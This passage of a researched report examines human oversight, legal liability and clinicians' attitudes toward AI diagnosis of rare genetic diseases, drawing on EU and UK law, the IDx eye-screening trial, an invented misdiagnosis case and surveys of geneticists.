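The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical product that needs independent assessment. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

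Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match a system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require a doctor to approve every diagnosis. Its fifth paragraph requires case-by-case checks only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With limited exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. A laboratory might therefore argue that auditing a sample of reports is enough, and an authority might reply that it isn't enough for a diagnosis that could lead parents to end a pregnancy.

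No court is likely to settle this soon, because the Article 14 duty has not taken effect. It was due to apply to medical products from August 2027, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the date is now 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the Act's directly applicable high-risk requirements. If legislators agree, Article 14 in its present form may never apply to genetic software. Software that a hospital develops for its own use may fall outside the high-risk category anyway, because it needs no independent assessment.

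### When a patient can refuse an automated decision

Europe's data-protection law already applies, and it's stricter. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can use health or genetic data to make such a decision only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must protect the person's rights in both cases. If it relies on consent, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the decision.

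It is debatable whether a diagnosis is a "decision". A laboratory could argue that it only supplied information and that the parents decided what to do. That argument would be hard to defend if the diagnosis automatically determined Nora's treatment or stopped further tests. A cautious laboratory would ask her parents to consent on her behalf and give them an easy way to have a specialist review the case. European law would then allow an autonomous diagnosis for families who choose one.

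Adding a person who only passes on the result might not avoid Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that when SCHUFA, a German company, produces a credit score, that is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. By analogy, a counsellor who only explains an AI diagnosis to Leo's parents would not make it a human decision, because she would need the authority and competence to change it.

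Individual countries can require more. Germany's Genetic Diagnostics Act allows only doctors to carry out diagnostic genetic examinations, and only the responsible doctor or the doctor who provided the genetic counselling may give the patient the result. A German laboratory therefore could not lawfully email an AI diagnosis to Nora's parents. They would have to hear it from a doctor, but the rule doesn't guarantee that the doctor would examine how the software had classified the variant.

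The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general restrictions on automated decisions but kept tight limits for sensitive data, including genetic data. A significant decision based on such data without "meaningful human involvement" still needs explicit consent or a legal basis with a substantial public interest. Whether involvement is meaningful depends on what the reviewer contributes, so a specialist who approves hundreds of reports without opening the evidence may not meet the requirement.

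### The eye-screening precedent

The FDA has already authorised AI to give patients a result that no clinician has checked. In April 2018, it allowed IDx, now Digital Diagnostics, to market a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy. This disease damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find the disease early. Many people with diabetes miss their regular eye examinations, so IDx designed the system for primary care clinics.

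A staff member with brief training takes two photographs of each eye. The software checks their quality, and the staff member retakes any that are too poor to read. The software then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient does not and should be tested again in 12 months.

*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system at ten primary care sites on 900 people with diabetes and no known history of retinopathy. For comparison, an independent reading centre assessed more detailed images of the same eyes. Among the 819 people with complete results, the system detected 87.2% of those who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. Both figures exceeded the targets the team had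 set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. The system gave a usable result for 96% of patients.

No rare-disease tool has yet passed a prospective trial like this one, but the accuracy shown in this trial was not especially high. Just under a quarter of the participants had more than mild retinopathy. At that rate, about 240 of every 1,000 patients would have the condition. The system would refer 209 of them, miss 31, and refer about 71 other people unnecessarily. About three in four referrals would be correct, far below the 99% certainty suggested earlier for an unreviewed genetic diagnosis.

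Those errors are tolerable because an eye specialist examines everyone the system refers, and people it clears return within a year. The software makes a screening decision without a clinician, but a clinician still examines the patient before treatment.

| Feature | Autonomous eye screening | Autonomous rare-disease diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is there more than mild retinopathy? | Which of over 8,000 diseases is it, if any? |
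| Patients | Adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy | People of any age with almost any symptoms |
| Input | Four photographs from a specified camera | Notes, examination findings, DNA, sometimes relatives' DNA |
| Frequency of the condition | Nearly one in four in the trial | Below one in a million for many diseases |
| Main evidence | Prospective trial with targets fixed in advance | Mostly retrospective tests on solved cases |
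| After a positive answer | Examination by an eye specialist | No automatic check |
| After a negative answer | Another test in 12 months | No standard date for another test |

IDx also accepted responsibility for its product and took out malpractice insurance. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, has argued that the makers of autonomous AI should be liable for its performance when clinics use it as intended. IDx could accept this liability partly because FDA's authorisation was so narrow, specifying the patients, the camera and the possible answers. A company that accepted liability for diagnosing any genetic disease, from any laboratory's data and any doctor's notes, would find it much harder to estimate what it might owe.

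Since that first authorisation, the FDA has cleared competing eye-screening systems. The closest genetic equivalent would be a tool limited to one narrow question, with a human examination after every positive result. ThinkRare, which only suggests referrals, roughly fits that description. The eye-screening decision offers little support for letting a program diagnose Nora's syndrome without a clinician's review.

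### What the professional societies say

Professional bodies insist on human review more strongly than the law does, but their statements are not binding in the same way. In its fact sheet, ASHG calls human experts "essential for reviewing AI's interpretations" and for communicating results with empathy. It also warns that little data is available for people from Africa, Asia and Latin America. The fact sheet is a short introduction for the public and doesn't specify who should review what, or how a laboratory could judge the quality of the review.

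Under NSGC's position statement (2026), genetic counsellors who use AI remain responsible for disclosing its use, checking that its information is accurate, validating clinical interpretations and making sure that decisions about care are appropriate. The society wants AI to complement, not replace, the human parts of counselling. It also calls for rigorous validation in diverse populations and open reporting of limitations and biases.

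Counsellors can't verify a diagnosis from the report alone, so an employer that expects them to follow the statement should give them the laboratory's evidence and a specialist to call.

ACMG, the most influential body for American laboratories, has said less about AI. Its *Points to Consider Statements* lists dozens of documents in development, on subjects from workplace genomic testing to the genetic evaluation of kidney donors, but none on AI. The list does include the update to the variant classification scheme, so laboratories may get a scheme that software can apply more easily before ACMG tells them which results a person should check.

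## Who is answerable when the diagnosis is wrong?

Rules on human oversight determine who should supervise a program, but not who answers for its mistakes. Answering for a mistake can mean explaining how it happened, being at fault for it, or compensating the person it harmed. Each of these can fall on a different person, or on nobody. For example, a laboratory may be able to explain an error exactly without having been careless, and a company may owe compensation even though nobody was at fault.

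### One error in an epilepsy clinic

Ida, an invented child, starts having seizures at seven months. A program analyses her exome and reports a variant in the gene SCN1A as the cause, which would mean she has Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy. Her neurologist therefore avoids carbamazepine, a common epilepsy drug that can worsen seizures in Dravet syndrome. But the variant is harmless, and Ida's seizures come from a small brain malformation that the first scan missed. Carbamazepine would probably have controlled them. At 14 months she has a long seizure that leaves her permanently disabled.

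The program classified the variant as likely pathogenic partly because it found no record of it in the general population. The laboratory was using last year's edition of the population database. The current edition came out four months before Ida's report and lists the variant in 30 healthy adults, which is strong evidence that it does not cause a severe disease of infancy. Ida's healthy mother also carries the variant, but nobody had tested her.

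Under decision support, a clinical geneticist reviews the report and signs it. She has never met Ida, and the hospital gives her four hours to review 40 reports, or six minutes each. Her screen shows the classification, a confidence score and some references, but not the edition of the database. Under autonomous diagnosis, the program sends the same report straight to the neurologist and Ida's parents.

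| | Knew | Controlled | Could have checked | If nobody reviews the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneticist | The program's answer, but little about Ida | Her signature | The current database, the mother's DNA | Has no part in it |
| Laboratory director | Which database edition the program used | Updates and the release of reports | Whether the new edition changed any results | Decides that reports can go out unreviewed |
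| Hospital | How many reports each reviewer had to clear | The choice of program and the reviewer's time | How many errors its reviewers catch | Decides that staff may act on unreviewed reports |
| Developer | How often the program was wrong in tests | Its design and warnings | Whether it would run on an old database | Sets the confidence needed for release |

The explanation is the same in both versions, and anyone who can see which database edition the program used could find it in minutes, but deciding fault and compensation is harder.

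### Negligence when a person signs

A patient who wants damages from a clinician must usually prove negligence. In *Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2020), the US District Court for the District of South Carolina explained that the defendant must have owed the patient a duty of care, breached it through a careless act or omission, and caused an injury by doing so. The injury must have been foreseeable, and it must not have been one that would have happened without the breach.

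A clinician is careless if she falls below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful professional would do in the same circumstances. Ida's parents would need an expert witness to say that a reasonably careful geneticist would have tested the mother, because most children with Dravet syndrome have a new variant that neither parent carries. The defence could reply that nobody can arrange this test in six minutes. That reply would be stronger if most hospitals allowed only six minutes, but common practice no longer decides whether a clinician was careless. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that American and German courts increasingly consider what a competent physician would do with the knowledge and resources available.

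The South Carolina case was the reverse of Ida's. Amy Williams's son began having seizures at about four months. His neurologist suspected Dravet syndrome but added carbamazepine because two other drugs had failed and the diagnosis was uncertain. In June 2007, Athena Diagnostics, a laboratory that Quest now owns, reported the boy's SCN1A variant as a VUS. The boy died in January 2008 after a seizure. An expert for his mother testified that the laboratory should have called the variant pathogenic, and that without carbamazepine he would probably not have had the fatal seizure.

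The judge ruled for the laboratory, Athena, in 2020 without a trial. Athena had faxed and posted the report to the geneticist who ordered it, but he couldn't remember reading it. There was no evidence that the neurologist received it. Williams therefore couldn't show that a different classification would have changed her son's treatment. The judge also found no support for the claim that "variant of uncertain significance" (VUS) was the wrong classification in 2007.

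Williams also faced a time limit. South Carolina allows at most six years to sue a health care provider for malpractice, and the state's supreme court had decided that a genetic laboratory counts as one. The six years ran from the date of the report and ended in June 2013, but Williams first saw the report in September 2014.

The DNA Exchange's *What A Mess* (2020), written by a genetic counsellor, blames poor communication between nearly everyone involved. It adds that Williams might owe about $140,000 in court sanctions over deleted or withheld documents. Qualified people handled every stage of this diagnosis, yet the court found nobody at fault and the family received no compensation, so human involvement doesn't guarantee that anyone will be answerable.

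### Following the AI or overruling it

Ida's geneticist could also have been sued if she had rejected a correct diagnosis, because the family's lawyer could have pointed out that the program was right.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this would count heavily against her. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. When a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, about 56% of participants sided with the patient if the case didn't mention AI, 50% if the AI had missed the bleeding too, and nearly three quarters if the AI had found it.

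When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong helped the radiologist, and only a third sided with the patient. A geneticist could rarely use this defence today, because few tools have reliable error rates for individual diseases.

Unlike those radiologists, who missed a real problem, Ida's geneticist accepted a false one. Tacconelli's experiment included physicians who accepted bad advice, though the advice was about a chemotherapy dose. Participants read that an AI had recommended a standard or an unusual dose, that the physician had accepted or rejected the advice, and that the patient was harmed. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other careful physicians could have made the same decision.

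When the AI recommended the standard dose, American participants rated physicians who accepted the advice 5.45 on average, and those who rejected it 4.74. German physicians, whose colleagues advise courts as experts, gave average ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) had used the same design with 2,000 American adults, and the newer American results replicated its findings. On this evidence, rejecting unusual AI advice offers doctors little extra protection, although some legal scholars had predicted that fear of being sued would stop them from following it.

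The new study analysed only about half of its American participants, after excluding those who didn't finish or failed attention checks. Real jurors also hear evidence from both sides and discuss it before they decide. Even so, the experiments give a reviewer little legal reason to overrule a program. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology studies, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of disagreeing with AI have become too serious. Reviewers who defer to AI for that reason will catch fewer wrong diagnoses.

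Reading the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result may reduce the pressure. Penn State reports that 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed on a scan that an AI had flagged. Almost 75% thought he had failed in his duty when he read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when he had also read it beforehand. His error and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, so jurors were giving him credit for the extra reading. A second reading takes longer, as the study's lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, acknowledged to AJMC (2026), and Ida's geneticist doesn't have time for even one proper reading.

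### The reviewer who absorbs the blame

EMARKETER notes that liability frameworks generally assume that physicians who use AI still exercise independent judgement. Ida's geneticist could hardly do that. If reading a patient's notes, checking the database and arranging a parent's test takes half an hour, 40 reports need 20 hours, and she has four hours. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame for a system that other people designed and control.

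The geneticist bears some of the blame, since she could have refused to sign reports she had no time to check. How much depends on whether she could realistically refuse and whether she warned the hospital. A court could also find the hospital negligent for the workload it set. Employers usually pay for their employees' negligence, so the hospital might compensate Ida while the finding of fault went on the geneticist's professional record.

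If a hospital plants errors to test its reviewers and they catch only one in ten, it can no longer honestly call their signatures a safeguard. It would also have trouble defending itself if it knew the result and changed nothing.

### When nobody has signed

Under autonomous diagnosis, there is no reviewer to blame for Ida's report. It is hard to blame the neurologist instead, because doctors normally rely on laboratory reports and he has no training in classifying variants. Some philosophers argue that nobody else can fairly be blamed either, which Andreas Matthias called the "responsibility gap" in 2004. They reason that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and nobody who builds or uses a machine that learns from data can predict everything it will do. The machine can't bear the blame itself, so nobody would be responsible for some of the harm it causes.

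In 2017, the European Parliament raised a legal version of this concern, warning that ordinary liability rules dealt poorly with robots that learn from experience and act in unforeseeable ways (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

But the gap in responsibility is narrower than that. Nobody could have predicted that the program would misclassify Ida's variant in particular, but the developer and the laboratory director knew it would misclassify some. If they release every diagnosis from a tool that is right 94% of the time, they have accepted about six wrong diagnoses in every hundred, and they can answer for that choice. They were also careless in ordinary ways, because the director let the database go out of date and the developer let the program run on it.

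Some errors would happen even if everyone were careful. If the 30 healthy adults had not appeared in the database until a year after Ida's report, nobody would have been at fault, whether an AI or a careful geneticist had made the diagnosis. But with autonomous diagnosis, Ida's parents have no person who judged her case and can explain the decision to them. A good record may be enough for someone who values explanations mainly because they prevent further errors, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks whoever decided about a child owes the parents an account.

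Patients can be compensated even when no one deserves blame. A developer can accept liability by contract, as the maker of the eye-screening system did, and insure against it. Suppose a laboratory releases 10,000 autonomous diagnoses a year, a tenth of the wrong ones cause serious harm, and each of those cases costs €500,000. At 99% accuracy, there would be ten serious cases a year, costing €500 per diagnosis. At 94%, the cost would rise to €3,000 per diagnosis. An insurer couldn't set a sensible premium without a prospective trial, which rare-disease tools still lack.

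A single claim can be far larger than this. The law firm GRSM defended a genetic testing company against a family seeking more than $150 million. The company had classified a variant in the mother as uncertain and had not reported it before her child was born. The firm says it secured a "significant victory" ten days before trial.

A no-fault fund could pay Ida's family without proof that anyone was careless. It would still have to decide whether the report caused her injury, the point on which Williams's claim failed. It could also pay families without finding out what went wrong. To encourage care, the fund could investigate each case and charge more to developers whose programs made more mistakes.

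Mandatory audits could find errors before anyone makes a claim, but random checks are better at estimating an overall error rate than at finding a particular mistake. Suppose five of the laboratory's 10,000 families received a false diagnosis because of Ida's variant. If auditors check a random 2% of reports, they have only about a 10% chance of examining any of the five. When a piece of evidence changes, they would do better to recheck every report that relied on it.

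### Europe's new rules on defective software

The European Union is about to make compensation for faulty software easier to obtain. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI that customers use over the internet, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. Ida's parents would have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

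A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer could argue that no diagnostic program is perfect and that one wrong answer doesn't make it defective. Ida's parents would have a better case if they focused on the database, because the program ran on an old edition without alerting anyone. A general warning that results may be wrong wouldn't make a defective program safe. But if the developer had supplied the new edition and the laboratory hadn't installed it, the laboratory might bear more of the blame.

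The parents wouldn't have to explain how the AI works. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. A court must also presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence or keep logs in the program, where the law requires them. The developer can try to rebut the presumption in any of these cases.

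The directive also prevents a developer from reducing its liability to a patient because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The developer would owe Ida the same amount whether or not a geneticist had missed the error. National law may still let the developer recover some of that money from the hospital, so the rule protects patients more reliably than it protects reviewers.

A hospital that builds a program for its own use counts as a manufacturer, even if it is publicly funded. A hospital that only uses a program it bought does not, so a family would normally have to prove that the hospital was negligent. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects. The directive also excludes information and services as such. A laboratory could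 argue that it provided a service, and its software supplier could argue that a wrong diagnosis is only information. Ida's parents could answer that the program caused the harm by running as designed.

Families can claim for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not for purely financial loss. They have three years from when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is liable. In most cases, the right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, so if a developer supplied a program in 2027 and it misdiagnosed a child in 2036, her family would have until 2037 to start a claim. The limit rises to 25 years if an injury is slow to appear, but that may not help a child whose injury is obvious if nobody discovers the error that caused it in time.

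Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that older programs stay under the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for a time. A substantial modification can bring an old program under the new rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that by June 2026 only Hungary had passed the national law the directive requires, while ten other countries had published drafts. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) says that Ireland had not published a draft.

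A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to fill gaps in the ordinary rules, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Claims against a careless hospital or geneticist therefore still depend on national law.

The United Kingdom may follow the EU in treating software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has proposed this for both software and AI. The consultation ends on 14 January 2027, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability*. For now, British families may have to rely on older law. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes a draft legal statement on how far existing product law and professional negligence rules apply to AI.

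### Relatives and answers that change

A false genetic diagnosis can injure someone the laboratory has never heard of. Ida's cousin Tom has a seizure at age one. Because of Ida's diagnosis, his hospital tests him only for her variant, finds it, and keeps him off carbamazepine too. To sue Ida's laboratory for negligence, Tom's parents would first have to show that it owed him a duty of care.

American courts have disagreed about doctors' duties to relatives even when the genetic risk was real. Florida's supreme court held in 1995 that a doctor need only warn the patient. A New Jersey court said the following year that this might not always be enough. Tom's position would be simpler under the EU directive, because anyone injured by a defective product can claim, even if they were not the patient. National law decides whether people such as Ida's parents can also claim for what they suffer because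 of her injury.

A lab can also reclassify a variant after issuing its report. The DNA Exchange says that Athena reclassified the variant in Williams's case as pathogenic in April 2009, without citing any new evidence. Williams's son had died, but the information still mattered to her because she might have another child. She learned of the change in 2014, when she asked a genetic counsellor for the report before considering a second pregnancy.

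The law has no clear general rule about who should have told her. In a comment below the article, a reader suggested that patients should own their results. Williams replied by asking how often a parent was supposed to phone the laboratory, every month or once a year. She added that when she tried to speak to the laboratory's genetic counsellor in 2015, the laboratory told her its licence didn't allow direct contact with patients.

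Software that rechecks old cases makes the question more pressing, because a laboratory that has received an alert cannot claim it did not know the answer had changed. If courts punished only ignored alerts, laboratories would have a reason not to run the software. A duty to recontact patients should therefore come with a duty to search old cases at reasonable intervals, and with money to pay for both. The search must also cover people who, like Ida, already have a diagnosis.

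The laboratory is best placed to notice a change, and the clinic is usually better able to find the family. A workable rule would require the laboratory to send a revised report and the clinic to confirm within 30 days that it had told the family. If the clinic didn't confirm, the laboratory would contact the family directly, using details and permission obtained before the test. Thirty days would be too long for Ida, who is missing a drug she needs. A withdrawn diagnosis that affects treatment should prompt a phone call the same day.

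### Records that make an error traceable

None of this works unless someone can reconstruct what happened. The records must cover both the program's work and the decision to release the report, so the two arrangements need different records.

| What an investigator needs to know | Decision support | Autonomous diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| What the program worked from | DNA file, symptoms and who recorded them, program version, database editions | The same |
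| How it reached its answer | Scores, filters, discarded variants and references | The same |
| Why the report went out | Reviewer's name, what she saw, her first opinion, any changes and her reasons | Release rule, confidence threshold, automatic checks passed, and who approved that version |
| Whether review or auditing worked | Time per report, workload, results of planted errors | Audit results and what the laboratory did about them |
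| Who acted on it | Who received and opened the report, and any change in treatment | The same |
| Who else may be affected | An index of every report that relied on the same variant or evidence | The same |

A record of who opened the report might have prevented the failure in Williams's case, because someone could have noticed that the report had not reached the neurologist. Her lawyers also struggled to find out how the laboratory updated its classifications. According to her expert witness, they first learned in December 2019, nearly four years after she sued, that the laboratory had a committee for this.

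If the program uses a language model, the laboratory must save its instructions, search results and full output when it runs the case, because the model may give a different answer if the case is run again. Matheson advises companies to keep easily retrievable evidence of a product's safety and performance, and of their decisions about it. For genetic reports, 25 years would be a sensible minimum, since that matches the longest EU time limit and Ida's younger relatives may be having children by then.

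Reviewers may fear that detailed logs will be used against them. A log showing that Ida's geneticist spent six minutes on the report would make the geneticist look careless, unless the hospital also had to keep the schedule that assigned her 40 reports in four hours.

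## What do clinical geneticists expect for their own practice?

Ida's geneticist had six minutes for each report, so she would probably welcome software that took over some of her work. Surveys and interviews in the United States, Germany and Australia suggest that most of her colleagues would too. They expect AI to suggest diagnoses and reduce their workload, and the Australians insisted on a final human check. But none of the main studies asked geneticists directly whether a diagnosis could ever reach a family without review, so the evidence on that question is only indirect.

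### A survey of American genetics professionals

The most detailed figures come from Berkstresser, Ledgister Hanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics: current practice and attitudes among the clinical genetics workforce*. They surveyed 215 people online between October 2023 and June 2024, emailing some directly and reaching others through a flyer sent to training programme directors and professional organisations.

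The participants included 83 genetic counsellors, 61 genetic counselling students and 54 medical geneticists. The rest were physician assistants, nurses and doctors still training in genetics. The overall percentages mostly reflect the views of the counsellors and counselling students, who outnumbered the medical geneticists by almost three to one.

The survey first appeared as a preprint, before peer review. Omnicuris (2026), an education site for doctors, gives the same figures as the preprint and reports that the journal *Genetics in Medicine* published the survey in July 2026. The newest responses were two years old by then.

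For opinion questions, participants rated statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". There was no neutral option, so anyone without a view had to agree, disagree or skip the question. Berkstresser and colleagues then combined the two levels of agreement, which counts weak and strong agreement equally.

| Statement | Result | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
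| AI is inappropriate as a diagnostic support application | 84.1% disagreed | Whether AI could diagnose without a person checking |
| I am willing to delegate work to AI | 80.6% agreed | Which work, and who checks it |
| AI is an appropriate solution to relieve workload | 72.8% agreed | Whether it should relieve people of reviewing |
| AI provides reliable outputs | 70.9% agreed | Which tool, and how often it may be wrong |
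| I need further regulation before I bring AI into my practice | 81.9% agreed | What the regulation should require |
| New AI applications for genetics need input from professionals | 99.5% agreed | Whether each diagnosis needs it too |

The first result is the easiest to misread because the statement doesn't mention review in either of its versions. Berkstresser and colleagues word it as "diagnostic support application" in their table and, more broadly, as "diagnostic purposes" in their text. Nora's geneticist could happily let Face2Gene suggest Cornelia de Lange syndrome, and so reject the statement, but still refuse to make the diagnosis until she had seen the parents' DNA results.

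The answers on delegation are similarly ambiguous. Almost all respondents (94.6%) thought that clinical genetics professionals have too much work, and 93.6% would delegate some of it to other people. A geneticist who gives a case to a trainee normally checks the result, so one who would delegate to AI may still want to check its work. The statement could also cover insurance letters, which most people would willingly delegate.

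### Using AI without knowing it

The team first asked clinicians how often they used AI in the clinic, without explaining what it meant by the term, and 51.6% said never. The clinicians then read a short tutorial on six uses: facial analysis, genomic testing, general chatbots, clinical chatbots, summaries of family and medical histories, and risk assessment. When the team asked again, 75.8% reported at least some use.

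After reading six paragraphs, the clinicians recognised that they had already been using AI, since they had no time to adopt a new tool while reading. More than half had used facial analysis, and 62.1% had used genomic test results that AI helped to produce. Omnicuris nevertheless presents this recognition as a rise in use and claims that brief tutorials can dramatically increase adoption, but the survey did not measure adoption.

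The clinicians' mistake matters more for patients. A geneticist cannot give an AI classification extra scrutiny if she doesn't know AI produced it. She might, for instance, count a laboratory's opinion and a program's score as two pieces of evidence when the laboratory relied on the same program. Laboratories could prevent this by stating on each report which steps AI performed.

The tutorial also raised the share of people who called AI applications beneficial or highly beneficial from 86.5% to 97.2%. This is weaker evidence than the change in reported use, because people who have just read what a tool is for may rate it more highly. The survey also had no comparison group that read something else.

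About four in five participants wanted more regulation before they used AI in their practice, yet about three quarters of the clinicians were already using it. Some may have meant regulation of newer tools such as chatbots, and others may not have thought of Face2Gene or a laboratory's software as AI until they went through the tutorial.

### Geneticists had more doubts than counsellors

Of 52 medical geneticists, 27 (51.9%) agreed that AI provides reliable outputs, compared with 66 of 78 genetic counsellors (84.6%). A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But 52 answers are too few to show whether most American geneticists consider AI's outputs reliable. Even if the sample were random, the share who do could be anywhere from about 39% to 65%.

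Unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't explain the geneticists' doubts. They were more likely than counsellors to say AI applications were accessible to them (57.4% against 32.1%), and less likely to say they lacked knowledge of AI (67.9% against 85.9%). They may have seen more of AI's mistakes. They may also have had a different tool in mind, since "AI" could mean Face2Gene to a geneticist and a chatbot that explains inheritance to a counsellor.

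The geneticists' figure is more relevant because they would review the diagnosis. The overall figure of 70.9% overstates their confidence.

Berkstresser and colleagues also report that 97.5% of counsellors and 67.9% of medical geneticists wanted more regulation. However, their counts for the separate professions add up to 126 people in favour, while they give only 113 for all clinicians combined. At least one figure must be wrong, so the gap between the professions may be smaller or larger than it appears.

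Laboratory geneticists are largely missing from the survey. *The 2023 medical genetics workforce in the United States* (Lyon, Maiese and colleagues, 2025) includes them in the workforce, but Berkstresser and colleagues recruited physicians, counsellors, nurses and physician assistants. The survey therefore can't show what most of the people who classify variants and sign reports think about handing those tasks to AI.

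### How German geneticists use Face2Gene

People's opinions of AI in general may differ from how they use a tool they know. For *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 geneticists at university hospitals in six German cities between October 2023 and April 2024. Ten used Face2Gene routinely, three used it occasionally, and two had tried it and stopped.

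When the interviewers asked about AI in genetics generally, 10 of the 15 hoped it would support clinical care, eight hoped for greater efficiency and seven for better diagnosis. Nine feared misuse, and eight feared that people would trust it too much. Three mentioned bias, and two mentioned the loss of professional skills. The questions were open, so the counts show only how many raised each risk unprompted, and more than two might have worried about lost skills if asked directly.

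Twelve of the 15 geneticists reported good experiences with Face2Gene. One said that colleagues "would never make a diagnosis based on this alone without molecular correlation". That geneticist was asking for a DNA result, not human review. Software can also combine facial analysis with DNA data, as in the PEDIA study, so the remark is compatible with a program that issues the diagnosis itself once it has the sequencing data.

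The app added to the geneticists' work because they had to obtain a separate consent, take or find a photograph, and upload it. Nine used the app before genetic testing to form a first impression, four used it alongside testing, and three sometimes used it afterwards to help judge a DNA result. Twelve said time pressure affected whether they used it, and one explained that being busy made them less likely to use it.

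One participant thought Face2Gene was most useful early in a career, because experienced colleagues often already have a diagnosis in mind and use the app to support it. But the trainees who rely on it most are the least able to tell when it is wrong, and senior clinicians may take a matching result as confirmation even if they have misjudged a feature and the app's result is wrong for the same reason.

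The small sample probably over-represents people who like the app. Wenderott and colleagues had hoped for about 30 participants and also invited paediatricians, but only geneticists replied. Paediatricians might have answered quite differently, since they see many more children without a genetic disease and often have less time for each child.

### The final check in Australia

Australian staff said more explicitly that they wanted a person to review results. In August 2022, King and colleagues held six online focus groups about automated reanalysis with 21 people, 11 from clinics and ten from laboratories. Six participants were clinical geneticists, including three trainees.

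Each group began with a presentation on the estimated 17,000 Australians who might benefit from reanalysis. The researchers then proposed a system, similar to Talos, in which software would search stored data and flag suspicious variants. A laboratory would assess each flagged variant, and the result would go to the clinician who ordered the test.

The participants supported the idea, even though they expected it to increase their work at first. One medical scientist said of the 17,000 unsolved cases, "I can't get it out of my head." The participants thought automation would shorten waits, spare families having to ask for a new search, and find people clinics had lost touch with.

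They still considered it essential that a person review a result before it was disclosed. A genetic pathologist said someone has to make sure the finding is real and matters for the patient. Others worried that false positives would harm patients, or that doctors without genetics training would pass on a result without understanding what it meant for relatives.

These answers are good evidence that the staff valued a human check, but only weak evidence of how much. The proposal already included a laboratory assessment, so participants didn't have to choose between keeping the check and getting results sooner. The researchers could have asked whether participants would still insist on review if it meant searching each file every three years instead of every month. Some might have said yes, and their reasons would have been useful.

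The groups disagreed about how much they needed to know about the software. Some wanted to see how it had reached its results to understand its limits. One clinical scientist would question the process only if the flagged variants kept turning out to be wrong. That approach would reveal too many false alarms, but not missed diagnoses.

Participants also doubted that the software would receive up-to-date information about symptoms. One counsellor had worked with clinicians who refused to enter any data, preferring paper or email. If nobody updates Nora's record, a monthly search will keep comparing her DNA with the symptoms she had at age three.

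Participants were unsure who should run such a system. Laboratories use different software, so one participant suggested that each might have to reanalyse its own cases. Others preferred a national platform, which could follow patients who moved between states. They also disagreed on how to prioritise reanalysis results. One counsellor would have put them first, while a genetic pathologist would have put them last because these patients often had no active appointment.

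Their legal worries were mostly about recontacting patients, not about who would pay for a wrong diagnosis. They asked what the law would require if they had a result but could not reach the patient. A clinical scientist wondered what to do if a family withdrew consent after the software had flagged a variant, because "we can't unsee it." A counsellor asked when a result would enter the medical record and whether it could affect insurance. King and colleagues think such harm is very unlikely, and note that Australia is introducing laws to stop insurers from using genetic data in this way.

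The views date from three months before ChatGPT's public release, though King and colleagues published them only in March 2026. The researchers were developing an automated system themselves and recruited partly from people who had volunteered for further research, so anyone who thought such a system pointless would have been less likely to join.

### Do they expect AI to replace them?

Solomon, a co-author of the Berkstresser survey, expects fewer geneticists to supervise AI that works largely on its own. The survey's published results include no question about whether participants expected the same.

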